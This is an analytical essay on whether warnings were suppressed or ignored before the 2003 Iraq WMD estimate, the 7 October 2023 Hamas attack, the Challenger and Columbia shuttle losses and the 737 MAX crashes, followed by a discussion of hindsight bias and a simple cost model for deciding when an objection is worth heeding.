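In 2001, Iraq tried to buy 60,000 high-strength aluminium tubes. CIA analysts believed that Iraq wanted them for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium for nuclear weapons. Centrifuge experts at the US Department of Energy thought they were probably for artillery rockets. Iraq had already made rockets from tubes of the same alloy and dimensions, and the new tubes' walls were much thicker than a centrifuge needed. The experts gave these reasons in 2001, more than a year before the agencies wrote their joint estimate.

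That estimate, completed in October 2002, concluded that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme. Most agencies considered the attempts to buy the tubes compelling evidence of this. The opening summary noted that the Energy Department thought the tubes were probably not part of the programme, and included a longer dissent from the State Department's intelligence bureau, which did not find a compelling case that Iraq had an integrated programme to build nuclear weapons. After the 2003 invasion, American inspectors found that Iraq had not restarted the programme and concluded that the tubes were for rockets.

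The dissenting judgment came before the outcome, rested on better technical knowledge and was available to everyone who read the classified estimate. It is less clear whether anyone suppressed it. The public version mentioned that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons but did not identify them, so readers could not tell that the doubters included the government's own centrifuge experts. Congress voted to authorize war about ten days after the agencies finished the classified version, and few members seem to have read it. In 2003, a White House official told reporters that the president and the national security adviser had not read the footnotes in the 90-page document.

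There was also some obstruction before the estimate, when the CIA paid for tests of the tubes without involving the Energy Department. When the Senate Intelligence Committee, which investigated the failure in 2004, asked why, a CIA analyst replied that the agency was funding the tests and trying to prove something with them. This kept the best-qualified critics away from part of the evidence, though they could still state their conclusion.

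The Energy Department also weakened its own dissent. It rejected the argument based on the tubes but agreed, for other reasons, that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. That left only the State Department's bureau opposing the main conclusion, even though the centrifuge experts had rejected one of the most important pieces of evidence for it.

Bobby W. argued, in an article that was not about the tubes, that when analysts present an alternative view separately from the main argument, both they and their readers come to regard it as too unlikely to take seriously. The same criticism applies to the Iraq estimate, where a reader could accept the majority's whole argument and treat the dissent as a formality. The majority did not have to explain what would remain of its case if the Energy Department was right.

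The CIA's defenders can reply that the estimate disclosed the disagreement and that the army's specialists in foreign weapons supported the agency's view, advising that the tubes were a poor match for rockets. Iraq had also asked for unusually precise tubes at a high price. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors had discovered an Iraqi nuclear programme far more advanced than the agencies had believed, and many analysts did not want to underestimate Iraq again. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that the analysis had been badly wrong, but found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' conclusions. The commission had no authority to examine how policymakers used those conclusions, so its report did not settle whether the White House had misused them.

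Most of this evidence suggests that the CIA's analysts were sincerely mistaken. They sometimes defended their theory unfairly, but none of them admitted, as Graham did, that he had never believed the official figure. The best evidence of suppression is that the public version left out the dissenters' names, which kept citizens and most of Congress from judging how serious the disagreement was.

### Israel, 2023

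On 7 October 2023, the Palestinian armed group Hamas attacked Israel from the Gaza Strip, killing about 1,200 people and taking about 250 hostages. Israeli intelligence had obtained a Hamas plan for such an attack more than a year earlier. The plan, which the Israelis called "Jericho Wall", described a barrage of rockets, drones to disable the cameras and automatic guns along the border, and a mass assault on foot, on motorcycles and by paraglider.

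In July 2023, an analyst in Unit 8200, the army's signals-intelligence branch, warned that Hamas had just held a day-long exercise that closely followed the plan. According to emails the New York Times obtained, a colonel in the army division responsible for Gaza praised the analysis but called the exercise part of a "totally imaginative" scenario and suggested waiting patiently. The analyst insisted that the scenario was not imaginary and that the plan was designed to start a war.

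Before Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, Israeli intelligence officially judged that Hamas did not want a major war and could not carry out an invasion on that scale. After its own inquiries, the Israeli army reported in February 2025 that its worst-case scenario had been a ground attack at up to eight points on the border, but Hamas used more than 60 routes. A week later, Israel's domestic security service, Shin Bet, reported that it had received versions of Hamas's plan in 2018 and 2022 but had never treated it as a scenario to prepare for. In November 2025, a panel of retired officers who reviewed the army's inquiries concluded that the army had failed to give a warning despite having exceptional intelligence.

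The emails are good evidence that the analyst made the forecast before the attack. Young soldiers who watched the border through cameras also said they had reported suspicious training and digging, and some said superiors had told them to stop raising it. Most of these accounts became public after the attack, so they are weaker evidence of what the soldiers predicted, but they describe more direct suppression than the emails do.

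The analyst had better grounds than the colonel for taking the plan seriously, because Hamas was visibly practising it. But an exercise doesn't show whether or when an attack will follow. The analyst gave no date, and Hamas may not yet have chosen one.

The officers who held the official view had reasons for it. Hamas had stayed out of two recent rounds of fighting between Israel and a smaller group, Islamic Jihad, and seemed to want more permits for Gazans to work in Israel. Armies also write plans they never use. The inquiries found that Hamas had come close to attacking before and then held back, so officers could have already seen threatening preparations that led to no attack. On the night before the attack, they learned that Hamas members were activating Israeli SIM cards in their phones. Senior commanders discussed this and other signs for hours but took only limited precautions, because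 they still thought an exercise or some other explanation was more likely than an attack.

It isn't clear how far up the July warning went. The colonel knew about it, but Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu has denied seeing the Hamas plan before the attack. No one has produced evidence that the colonel dismissed the warning to protect a career or a policy. Officers who secretly believed it would have had a strong personal reason to reinforce the border, since Hamas overran the Gaza division's own headquarters. Like the bankers who lost their savings in 2008, these officers were themselves at risk, which suggests that they believed the official view. Military intelligence had a unit whose job was to argue against prevailing assumptions, but the belief that Hamas was deterred persisted.

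A sincere belief can still lead to suppression if it stops people from weighing the evidence against it. The colonel read the analyst's argument but had classified the plan as fantasy, and so did not treat a successful rehearsal of it as a reason to reconsider.

### How the cases differ

| Test | Vietnam, 1967 | Iraq, 2002 | Israel, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone made the forecast before the outcome | Yes, in memoranda from 1966 onwards | Yes, in technical analyses from 2001 onwards | Yes, in emails from July 2023 |
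| It was better founded than the official one | Yes for the size of the enemy's organization, less clearly for its fighting strength | Yes for the purpose of the tubes | Yes for the seriousness of the plan, but it gave no date |
| The owner knew of it | Yes | Yes in the CIA, but senior policymakers may not have read it closely | Yes in the Gaza division, uncertain higher up |
| The owner or a protective rule stopped it | Yes, by refusing to count the militias | Partly, by excluding critics from tests and leaving their names out of the public version | An officer dismissed it, apparently in good faith |

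The threat to the people who owned the official estimate explains the Vietnam case far better than the other two. MACV's leaders wrote at the time that they were worried about publicity, and some of their officers later admitted they had not believed the official number. The leaders behaved much like a manager who hides a forecast to protect a coalition. In their case, they were protecting the American public's support for the war.

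In the Iraq and Israel cases, the people responsible for the official estimate mostly seem to have believed it. They could print the objection or praise the analyst and still keep their estimate, so they had little need to silence anyone. An investigator who looked only for deleted reports and punished analysts would find many examples in the Vietnam files but might miss the other two cases.

Secrecy made all three disputes harder to resolve. Few people outside the agencies could examine the captured Viet Cong records, the specifications of the tubes or the Hamas plan, so the owner of each official estimate had unusual control over who could check it. An engineer who doubts a ship date, by contrast, can show colleagues the unfinished software.

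## What happened to engineers' warnings before Challenger, Columbia and the 737 MAX crashes?

Engineers could show their colleagues burned seals before the space shuttle Challenger was lost, film of falling debris before Columbia was lost, and simulator results before two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed. Investigators later collected the memos and questioned the people involved, so we know in unusual detail who heard the warnings and what they did next.

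### Damage that became acceptable

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) blamed the seals in a joint of one of the two booster rockets. Each joint had two rubber O-rings to keep hot gas in, and the second was supposed to hold if the first failed. Morton Thiokol made the boosters in Utah, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama supervised the work.

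The Commission traced the doubts about the joint back to 1977, when a pressure test showed that it opened slightly instead of tightening. Leon Ray, a Marshall engineer, reported that leaving the design alone was "unacceptable" and wrote two more memos, which the head of his branch signed. The Commission found no reply to either. In 1982, Marshall accepted that the second O-ring might not seal once the joint had opened, and reclassified the joint as one whose failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA then waived its rule requiring a backup. Several managers still believed that the joint had a backup in all but the worst cases.

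Nobody had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. When gas burned one on the second shuttle flight, in 1981, NASA and Thiokol began working out how much damage they could tolerate. They calculated that gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and tests showed that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing. In April 1985, gas burned 0.171 inches from a ring in the joint next to a booster's nozzle. That ring had never sealed, and the backup ring had saved the flight despite being damaged too.

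Meanwhile, a shuttle had flown in January 1985 with its O-rings at 53°F, the coldest so far. Gas had blown jet-black soot past the first ring in two of the "field joints" that connect a booster's segments. Thiokol told Marshall that cold made such leaks more likely, but called the condition "not desirable but is acceptable". Marshall's project office received an 18-page briefing on the problem, but by the time it reached NASA headquarters, it was a single page that did not mention temperature.

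Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist at Thiokol, wrote to the company's vice-president for engineering, Robert Lund, on 31 July 1985. He warned that if a field joint suffered the damage seen in April, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held, and that failure would be "a catastrophe of the highest order". Lund responded three weeks later by setting up a task force. But in October Boisjoly complained that management was not supporting the team, and his colleague Robert Ebeling began a report with the word "HELP!"

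In August, Thiokol and Marshall described every known case of the damage to officials at NASA headquarters and advised that the shuttle could safely keep flying while engineers looked for a fix. The Commission thought this briefing alone should have made headquarters act before the next flight. In July, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, had formally listed the problem as a constraint on launching, but he waived the constraint before every later flight, including Challenger's. In December, a Thiokol engineer asked to have the problem taken off the tracking list even though nobody had solved it, and later told the Commission this was "because I was asked to do it."

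### The night before the launch

On the afternoon of 27 January, Ebeling learned that the temperature at the Florida launch site might fall to 18°F overnight. The Commission reconstructed what followed from testimony and faxes. In a conference call at 5:45 p.m., Thiokol suggested delaying the launch until noon or the afternoon of the next day. In a second call at 8:45, its engineers presented their charts and Lund recommended not launching until the O-rings were at least 53°F.

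Boisjoly explained that cold rubber would seal more slowly, and compared it to plugging a crack with a brick instead of a sponge. When somebody asked for numbers, he said there were no data to quantify the risk, but that the conditions were "away from goodness". Someone else pointed out that soot had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F.

George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said the recommendation appalled him but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy rejected Thiokol's reasoning and asked whether NASA should wait until April. He later told the Commission that people had quoted the question out of context. He said he had been objecting to a new temperature rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one.

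Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, argued against launching. Thompson sketched the joint on a notepad and Boisjoly laid out photographs of the soot. Each stopped when he felt nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, made the final decision without the engineers. When the call resumed, Thiokol recommended launching. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

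Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept objecting after the call. He told the NASA managers that if something went wrong, he would not want to explain the decision to a board of inquiry. At about 11:30 p.m., Mulloy and Reinartz phoned Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle program. They discussed the ships that would recover the boosters in rough seas, but not the O-rings.

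Aldrich, the launch director, the head of the Kennedy Space Center and NASA's associate administrator for space flight all testified that they did not know Thiokol had objected. The launch director said he would have stopped the launch if he had known. Mulloy explained that Thiokol and Marshall had settled the matter at their own level, as they did many others. Marshall's director, William Lucas, heard at 5 a.m. that some Thiokol staff had been worried but that everyone now agreed.

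There is good evidence that managers suppressed the engineers' warning about Challenger. The engineers gave it before the launch, and everyone who owned the official judgment at Thiokol and Marshall knew about it. Managers then replaced it with the opposite recommendation, and the people who could have stopped the countdown heard neither the warning nor the reversal. It is harder to tell whether the warning was better founded than the decision to launch.

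### What the data could support

According to the Commission, the managers compared only the flights on which O-rings had suffered damage. Those flights had temperatures from 53°F to 75°F, with no obvious pattern. The pattern appears only when the undamaged flights are included. One warm flight's boosters sank at sea, which leaves 23 flights in the Commission's records:

| O-ring temperature | Flights with damage to a field joint | Flights without |
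|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 16 |

If temperature made no difference, there would be only about a 1 in 250 chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones. But from early 1984, technicians tested the field joints for leaks at a higher pressure, which blew holes in the protective putty and exposed the O-rings to more gas. All four cold flights came after this change, so it could account for some of their damage. Among the 15 flights tested at the higher pressure, all four cold ones were damaged, compared with two of the 11 warm ones. The probability of that pattern arising by chance is about 1 in 90, so the evidence is weaker but still strong.

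The link between cold and joint damage is weaker still if we also count damage to the nozzle joints, which was common in warm weather. On that count, 14 of the 23 flights had damage, and the four coldest would all be among them by chance about one time in nine. An engineer therefore needed to know that the field joints were the ones to worry about. Thiokol's engineers knew this and had written it in their reports the previous summer.

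In 1989 three statisticians, Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley, published a full analysis. The University of Waterloo has since used it to teach students the danger of judging a trend from part of the data. They estimated that at 31°F, the temperature at launch, the chance of a catastrophic field joint failure was at least 13%, and that waiting for 60°F would have cut it to about 2%. If 13% was right, Challenger had about seven chances in eight of avoiding such a failure. The estimates are very uncertain, because the one for 31°F extends the trend 22 degrees below the coldest earlier flight.

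The design expert Edward Tufte argued in *Visual Explanations* (1997) that the engineers could have prevented the launch with one good graph of damage against temperature. Boisjoly and three co-authors replied in 2002 that Tufte had misunderstood their argument, expected them to plot data they did not have, and confused O-ring temperature with air temperature. Flight records partly support this reply. The engineers mainly feared that gas would get past a field joint before the seal closed, and this had happened on only two flights, at 53°F and 75°F, which were too few for a graph to persuade anyone. Their case depended on the much worse soot on the colder flight, and on laboratory tests in which a compressed O-ring kept contact with metal at 100°F, lost it for 2.4 seconds at 75°F and had not regained it after ten minutes at 50°F.

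Still, Tufte had a point, because the Commission found that neither NASA nor Thiokol had ever compared damage with temperature across all the flights, even though the engineers had been working on the problem for months. With a table as simple as the one above, they could have answered the objection about the 75°F flight. The table would not have justified a limit of exactly 53°F, and Mulloy had some contrary evidence. An O-ring had sealed in two tests at 30°F, although not in a real joint, and a test motor had fired at 40°F without damage. The data supported delaying the launch much more strongly than predicting that the joint would fail.

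### Who had to prove what

That difference was decisive because the burden of proof had shifted. Thiokol normally had to convince Marshall that its boosters were ready to fly. Lund testified about that evening, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and the engineers could not. Boisjoly described the same reversal, which Lund said he did not notice until days later.

An estimated 13% chance of disaster will stop a launch if the manager needs evidence that the chance is below 1% before launching, but not if the manager needs evidence that disaster is more likely than not before stopping. In the second case, the launch can go ahead without anyone hiding or doubting the estimate. When data are scarce, neither side can prove much, so the decision goes against whichever side has to prove its case. This helps explain how managers could let the engineers speak at length and still leave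 them feeling ignored.

NASA's official estimates made it harder to argue for caution. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles. The chance of losing at least two in that many flights was about 39% if the engineers were right and about one in a million if the managers were.

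The engineers, however, disagreed about the chance that the shuttle's main engines would cause a mission failure. Those at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer, estimated 1 in 10,000, those at Marshall estimated 1 in 300, and an independent consultant estimated 1 or 2 in 100. NASA's management again said 1 in 100,000. The managers' figure may have been partly a target rather than a forecast. One NASA document stated that because the shuttle carried people, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0", and Feynman asked whether this meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

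### Did managers overrule the engineers, or had everyone accepted the risk?

The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed themselves and recommended launching at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, "to accommodate a major customer." The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that engineers and managers had together come to treat O-ring damage as normal, one flight at a time, a process she called the normalization of deviance. She rejected the idea that managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. In her view, each step had seemed reasonable given the one before, and people had followed the rules as they understood them.

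Vaughan's account fits the years before the launch better. The engineers' own reports mostly didn't call for grounding the shuttle, as they should have if managers had been hiding a danger that engineers wanted to stop. A Thiokol engineer wrote the justification for flying with a single reliable O-ring, and Boisjoly told the Commission that test data had made him comfortable with flying in normal temperatures. Ebeling did think that Thiokol should stop shipping boosters, but said that he had told "not the right people". After the cold flight in January 1985, Mulloy urgently requested a review of every case of O-ring damage, which suggests that he wasn't trying to bury the problem.

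The claim about rules is less secure. NASA required its centers to report launch constraints to the program's senior managers, and the Commission found that Marshall had not done so. But one of the lapses was a clerical error. When Thiokol asked to close the O-ring problem, Marshall's staff marked it closed before Mulloy had decided, so it did not come up as an open constraint in the review for Challenger.

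The evidence that managers overruled engineers is much stronger for the night before the launch. Thiokol's engineers no longer treated the risk as normal, because the cold had put it outside their experience. Their managers changed the recommendation within half an hour of hearing NASA, their customer, object. Mason cited tests in which rings had sealed with 0.125 inches cut away, a point he said had not come across clearly before. But those tests did not show whether a cold ring would move too slowly, which was the engineers' worry.

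We know less about why the managers gave way. Mason said the comments from Marshall made little difference to him, while Lund said they made him wonder what he had missed. McDonald testified that NASA had directed Thiokol to reassess its data, but Mulloy denied this. Some people suspected that the White House wanted the launch to take place before the president's State of the Union address. *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, notes that nobody ever proved this and mentions another theory, that Thiokol feared for its next booster contract. Boisjoly had warned in July 1985 that NASA might give the work to a competitor, but he thought this would happen if Thiokol failed to fix the joint.

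The two accounts are therefore compatible. Years of accepting O-ring damage had made launching the default, so the managers needed only to find the engineers' case unproven to go ahead. If everyone had regarded burned O-rings as a reason to stop flying, as the original design implied, Mulloy would have had to defend the launch.

### Columbia

The loss of Columbia seventeen years later followed a similar history. The original design rules forbade the shuttle's large fuel tank to shed any of its insulating foam. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB), debris nevertheless hit the shuttle on every flight, and NASA came to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. The board compared this with Vaughan's normalization of deviance. In October 2002, a large piece broke away from the same part of the tank that would later shed foam onto Columbia. For the first time, managers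 did not class such a foam loss as an anomaly they had to resolve before the next flight.

They were also short of time. NASA had promised to launch a section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. Senior managers denied that there was undue pressure, but many of the staff disagreed, and the board sided with the staff.

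Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later, a piece of foam up to 27 inches long hit its left wing at more than 400 miles an hour (NASA, 2013). Engineers saw the impact on film the next day but could not see the damage. They asked three times for images of the wing in orbit, and the accident investigation board counted at least eight further missed opportunities to discover the damage (Spaceflight Now). In one case, the engineer Rodney Rocha asked by e-mail whether the crew had been told to inspect the wing and got no answer (*Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*). Tim Furniss reported that its bureaucracy also kept NASA from accepting the National Imagery and Mapping Agency's offer of pictures.

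Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing Columbia's mission, learned that people had approached the Defense Department for images of the shuttle. She asked colleagues whether anyone had an official requirement for them, found nobody who did, and had the request withdrawn without asking the engineers who were assessing the damage. Those engineers had sent their own request through the engineering department instead of the mission's chain of command, and managers took this as a sign that the images were not essential. The engineers therefore had to show that the damage was serious before they could get the images they needed to show it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) concluded that NASA had again asked engineers to prove that a situation was unsafe.

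The suppression came early, when managers stopped the engineers from finding out enough to make a good forecast. The engineers' incomplete analysis suggested that Columbia would probably get home. On 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing during the return to Earth, and all seven astronauts died.

Ham seems to have sincerely believed that foam could not destroy the shuttle. But during the flight, she read the reasoning that managers had accepted after the October incident and wrote to a superior, "Rationale was lousy then and still is". She was worried about whether it would justify the next launch. This is hard to explain by sincere belief alone, because she saw that the argument for safety was weak but did not apply that doubt to the crew in orbit. Many managers also assumed that nothing could be done for the crew even if the wing was damaged, so the images seemed pointless. The board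 later described a rescue by another shuttle that would have been difficult and dangerous but might have worked.

### The 737 MAX's flight-control software

Boeing had commercial reasons to keep changes to the 737 MAX inconspicuous. It was competing with the Airbus A320neo, and JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists the resulting production pressure first among five causes of the disasters. Boeing had promised airlines that pilots of the older 737 would not need simulator training. It had agreed to cut the price for Southwest Airlines by $1 million per aircraft if regulators required that training.

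The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On 29 October 2018 and 10 March 2019, a faulty reading made the software push the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots lost control. The two crashes killed 346 people.

The most detailed account of what Boeing's staff had noticed beforehand is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, so it is not a neutral technical inquiry, but it draws on about 600,000 pages of records. It describes several warnings about MCAS:

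- In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds.
- In 2015, an engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor.
- In 2016, engineers discussed what would happen if it activated repeatedly. One did not consider this a safety issue, but noted that a pilot who fought the software could end up with the aircraft badly out of trim.
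- Later that year, Mark Forkner, the 737's chief technical pilot, told a colleague that MCAS was "running rampant" in a simulator.

None of these people predicted a crash. The engineers were mostly asking questions, and Boeing later suggested that Forkner was describing a simulator that did not yet work properly. Forkner had also asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aircraft, to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so he is not a typical suppressed dissenter. A jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022. The test pilot's result was the best-founded warning because it contradicted an assumption in the official safety case. At least four Boeing employees whose job was to represent the FAA's interests knew about the result, and the committee found no sign that they had told the FAA.

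Boeing's records also contain evidence of motive. Minutes from 2013 show that staff worried regulators might demand more testing and training if MCAS was presented as a new function. The minutes were written at the time of the decision, like the American commanders' cables about enemy numbers in Vietnam. They show that people wanted to avoid drawing attention to MCAS, but not that anyone thought it would kill passengers. According to AirInsight (2020), a trade publication, the committee concluded that Boeing had either dealt inadequately with internal concerns about MCAS or dismissed them.

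Some Boeing employees had reason to keep quiet. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents who did safety work on the FAA's behalf said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Those figures cover all kinds of certification work, not just MCAS.

After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix, the MAX might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing changed the software, assuming that a reminder to pilots would be enough in the meantime. The second crash came three months later. Nobody had to suppress a dissenting forecast in this case, because the alarming estimate was the FAA's own.

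### The factory in Renton

Ed Pierson, a senior manager at Boeing's factory in Renton, near Seattle, raised separate concerns about how the company built the MAX. He saw late parts, exhausted workers and a growing number of unfinished aircraft as Boeing increased production. In June 2018, four months before the first crash, he wrote to the head of the 737 program, recommended stopping the production line, and said he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing plane. The two met, but Boeing did not stop the line. After the first crash, Pierson wrote to the chief executive and then to the board.

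Pierson's warning was clear and early, and it reached someone with the power to act on it. But he was predicting manufacturing defects, and the main cause of both crashes was the design of MCAS. A perfectly built MAX would still have had software that relied on one sensor. In the first crash, that sensor was a second-hand replacement that a Florida repair shop had set incorrectly. In the second, Ethiopian investigators blamed an electrical fault dating from the aircraft's production, while American investigators thought a bird had probably hit the sensor. If the Ethiopians were right, poor workmanship helped start one of the accidents.

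Stronger support for Pierson's warning came in January 2024, when a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off because workers at Renton had not replaced the bolts that held it in place. Nobody died. The accident only partly confirms what Pierson saw in 2018, because it happened more than five years after his letter and Boeing had changed its managers and production rates several times since.

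## How often are unwelcome warnings right?

Ed Pierson's letter about the Renton factory became famous because two 737 MAX aircraft crashed soon after he wrote it. Other managers have presumably written similar letters about factories whose aircraft flew safely for decades, but no congressional committee has collected them, because investigators usually start from a disaster and look back for people who warned of it. The record therefore omits most of the ignored warnings that did not come true. If nearly all unwelcome warnings are wrong, a manager who ignores one may be using good judgment.

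Selection on outcomes, which means choosing cases because of how they ended, can make worthless warnings look impressive. Suppose ten people work on a series of projects, and each objects at random to one decision in ten. At least one of them will object to about 65% of the decisions, so an investigator will find an ignored warning before about 65% of the disasters, even though the objectors knew nothing. To learn anything from a warning that preceded a disaster, we need to know how often people gave similar warnings when nothing went wrong. The company prediction markets partly avoid this problem because researchers could score their forecasts whether or not the projects failed.

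### Hindsight

Knowing the outcome also changes how people read the evidence. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the classic experiments. Participants read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. One group was not told the outcome. The other four groups each read an extra sentence that presented a different outcome as the true one, so three groups read a false ending.

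Participants who weren't told the outcome gave the British a 34% chance of victory on average, while those told that the British had won gave them 57%. Participants told that the Gurkas had won gave that outcome a 38% chance, up from 21% among those told nothing. Every outcome in the events Fischhoff used seemed likelier to people who believed it had happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The reported outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Participants who thought the British had won paid more attention to a remark that British officers had learned caution after early defeats.

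Some such change is reasonable, since an outcome can teach people about the situation that produced it. Fischhoff therefore asked other participants to answer as they would have if they had not known the ending, but knowing it still raised their estimates by 9.2 points. Another group guessed the answers of students who did not know the ending, which is close to what an inquiry does when it judges a manager. Knowing the ending raised their guesses by 8.7 points.

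People's memories of their own forecasts shift in the same direction. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, participants in a related study estimated the chances of events such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they tried to recall their estimates. They overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened.

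Hindsight bias does not appear in every experiment. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in a database of repeated studies, lists one successful replication of Fischhoff's work, with 890 participants, and two failed ones. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants judged outcomes 61% likely in hindsight and 50% likely in foresight, a result much like Fischhoff's. But *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* reports that participants remembered their expectations as closer to the outcome than they had been, yet found the outcome less foreseeable than they had beforehand.

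Hindsight can affect how people judge even documents written before a disaster. A reader who knows what happened will probably find a warning memo more convincing than its recipient did.

### Signals and noise

Fischhoff says in *Judgment and Decision Making* that Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book on Pearl Harbor strongly influenced this research. Wohlstetter distinguished signals, which point to the real danger, from noise, which is information that points elsewhere. The American navy had received signals of the Japanese attack in 1941 among many other reports, and critics who knew the outcome blamed the commander, Husband Kimmel, for missing them. Fischhoff quotes Wohlstetter's remark that "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." Similarly, the Israeli officers who learned of Hamas's rehearsal in 2023 had to weigh it against earlier preparations that had led to nothing.

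The political scientist Richard Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, argued that no reorganization can prevent every intelligence failure. The evidence is often ambiguous, leaders have too little time to read it, and reforms weaken over time. Proposed remedies also have drawbacks. Giving dissenters as much influence as everyone else, for instance, strengthens mistaken arguments as well as accurate ones. Bobby W. similarly complained that official inquiries tend to imply that analysts would have been right with a little more information or coordination.

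Betts still blamed major failures mainly on the psychology of leaders, who often hear correct estimates and dismiss them. Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, describes the resulting paradox that accurate signals always exist before a major failure, yet failures are inevitable. Both can be true because a large agency will usually employ somebody who is right but have no reliable way to tell who it is.

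A forecaster can also have a good overall record and still be useless. Betts repeats an anecdote about a British Foreign Office official who served from 1903 to 1950, denied every year that war was coming, and claimed to have been "only wrong twice." If the official gave war a 0% chance in each of those 48 years, the forecasts would have an excellent Brier score of 2/48, or about 0.04, despite missing both world wars.

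### When is an objection worth heeding?

Warnings can be useful even if most of them are wrong. Suppose a company makes 200 decisions, of which 4 are dangerous. Its engineers object to 3 of the 4, and also to 10% of the 196 safe ones, or about 20. Only 3 of their roughly 23 objections, or 13%, are right. But an investigator who looks only at the disasters will find that the engineers warned about three-quarters of them.

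Suppose also that each dangerous decision causes a disaster costing 100 unless the company delays the decision, and that a delay costs 1 and always removes the danger. Heeding an objection then costs 1 and saves 13 on average. If the company ignores every objection, its four disasters cost 400. If it heeds them all, it pays about 123, made up of 23 for delays and 100 for the disaster nobody warned about. Delaying all 200 decisions would cost 200.

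In general, an objection is worth heeding if

p × D > c

where p is the chance that the objection is right, D is the cost of the disaster and c is the cost of the delay. In the example, p has to be above only 1%. The answer changes if the danger is rarer or milder, or if delay is more expensive.

| Change to the example | Objections that are right | Average saving from heeding one | Cost of delay | Worth heeding? |
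|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 13 | 1 | Yes |
| Engineers object to half the safe decisions | 3% | 3 | 1 | Yes |
| A delay costs 20 | 13% | 13 | 20 | No |
| A dangerous decision causes disaster one time in 20 | 13% | 0.7 | 1 | No |
| Only 4 decisions in 20,000 are dangerous | 0.15% | 0.15 | 1 | No |

In the original example, heeding objections could be worthwhile even if the engineers knew nothing. If they objected at random to 10% of all decisions, 2% of their objections would be right, and heeding one would still save 2 on average for a cost of 1. But delaying any randomly chosen decision would save just as much. To find out whether the engineers know something, the company has to compare the decisions they objected to with the rest. In the original example, 13% of the decisions they objected to are dangerous, compared with only about 0.6% of the rest, so the company can sensibly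 go ahead when nobody objects.

A manager may find this hard to learn from experience. When 13% of objections are right, a manager who hears ten has about a one-in-four chance of hearing no correct ones. That manager could sincerely conclude that the engineers' warnings are always false alarms.

People may also ignore the next warning from someone who raised a false alarm. Israel's chief of staff, David Elazar, expected an attack in May 1973 that did not come. According to an account that Betts cites, Elazar lost credibility because of this mistake and could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers before Egypt and Syria attacked that October.

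As with Google's executive hire, acting on a correct warning can make it look wrong. Betts notes that an attacker may call off a war because it has lost the element of surprise. If the company in the example acted on every objection, it would see about 23 delays, none followed by a disaster, and one disaster that its engineers had failed to predict.

### Near misses

Luck can also make a correct warning look wrong. If one of the four dangerous decisions ends in disaster and the other three only come close, an organization that counts only disasters will credit its engineers with at most one correct objection. In the years before the Challenger disaster, shuttles returned safely with burned O-rings.

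Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to success, to failure, or to a near miss in which chance prevented a failure. They rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one, and both clearly higher than the one who failed. In further experiments, people who learned of near misses chose riskier options than people who did not.

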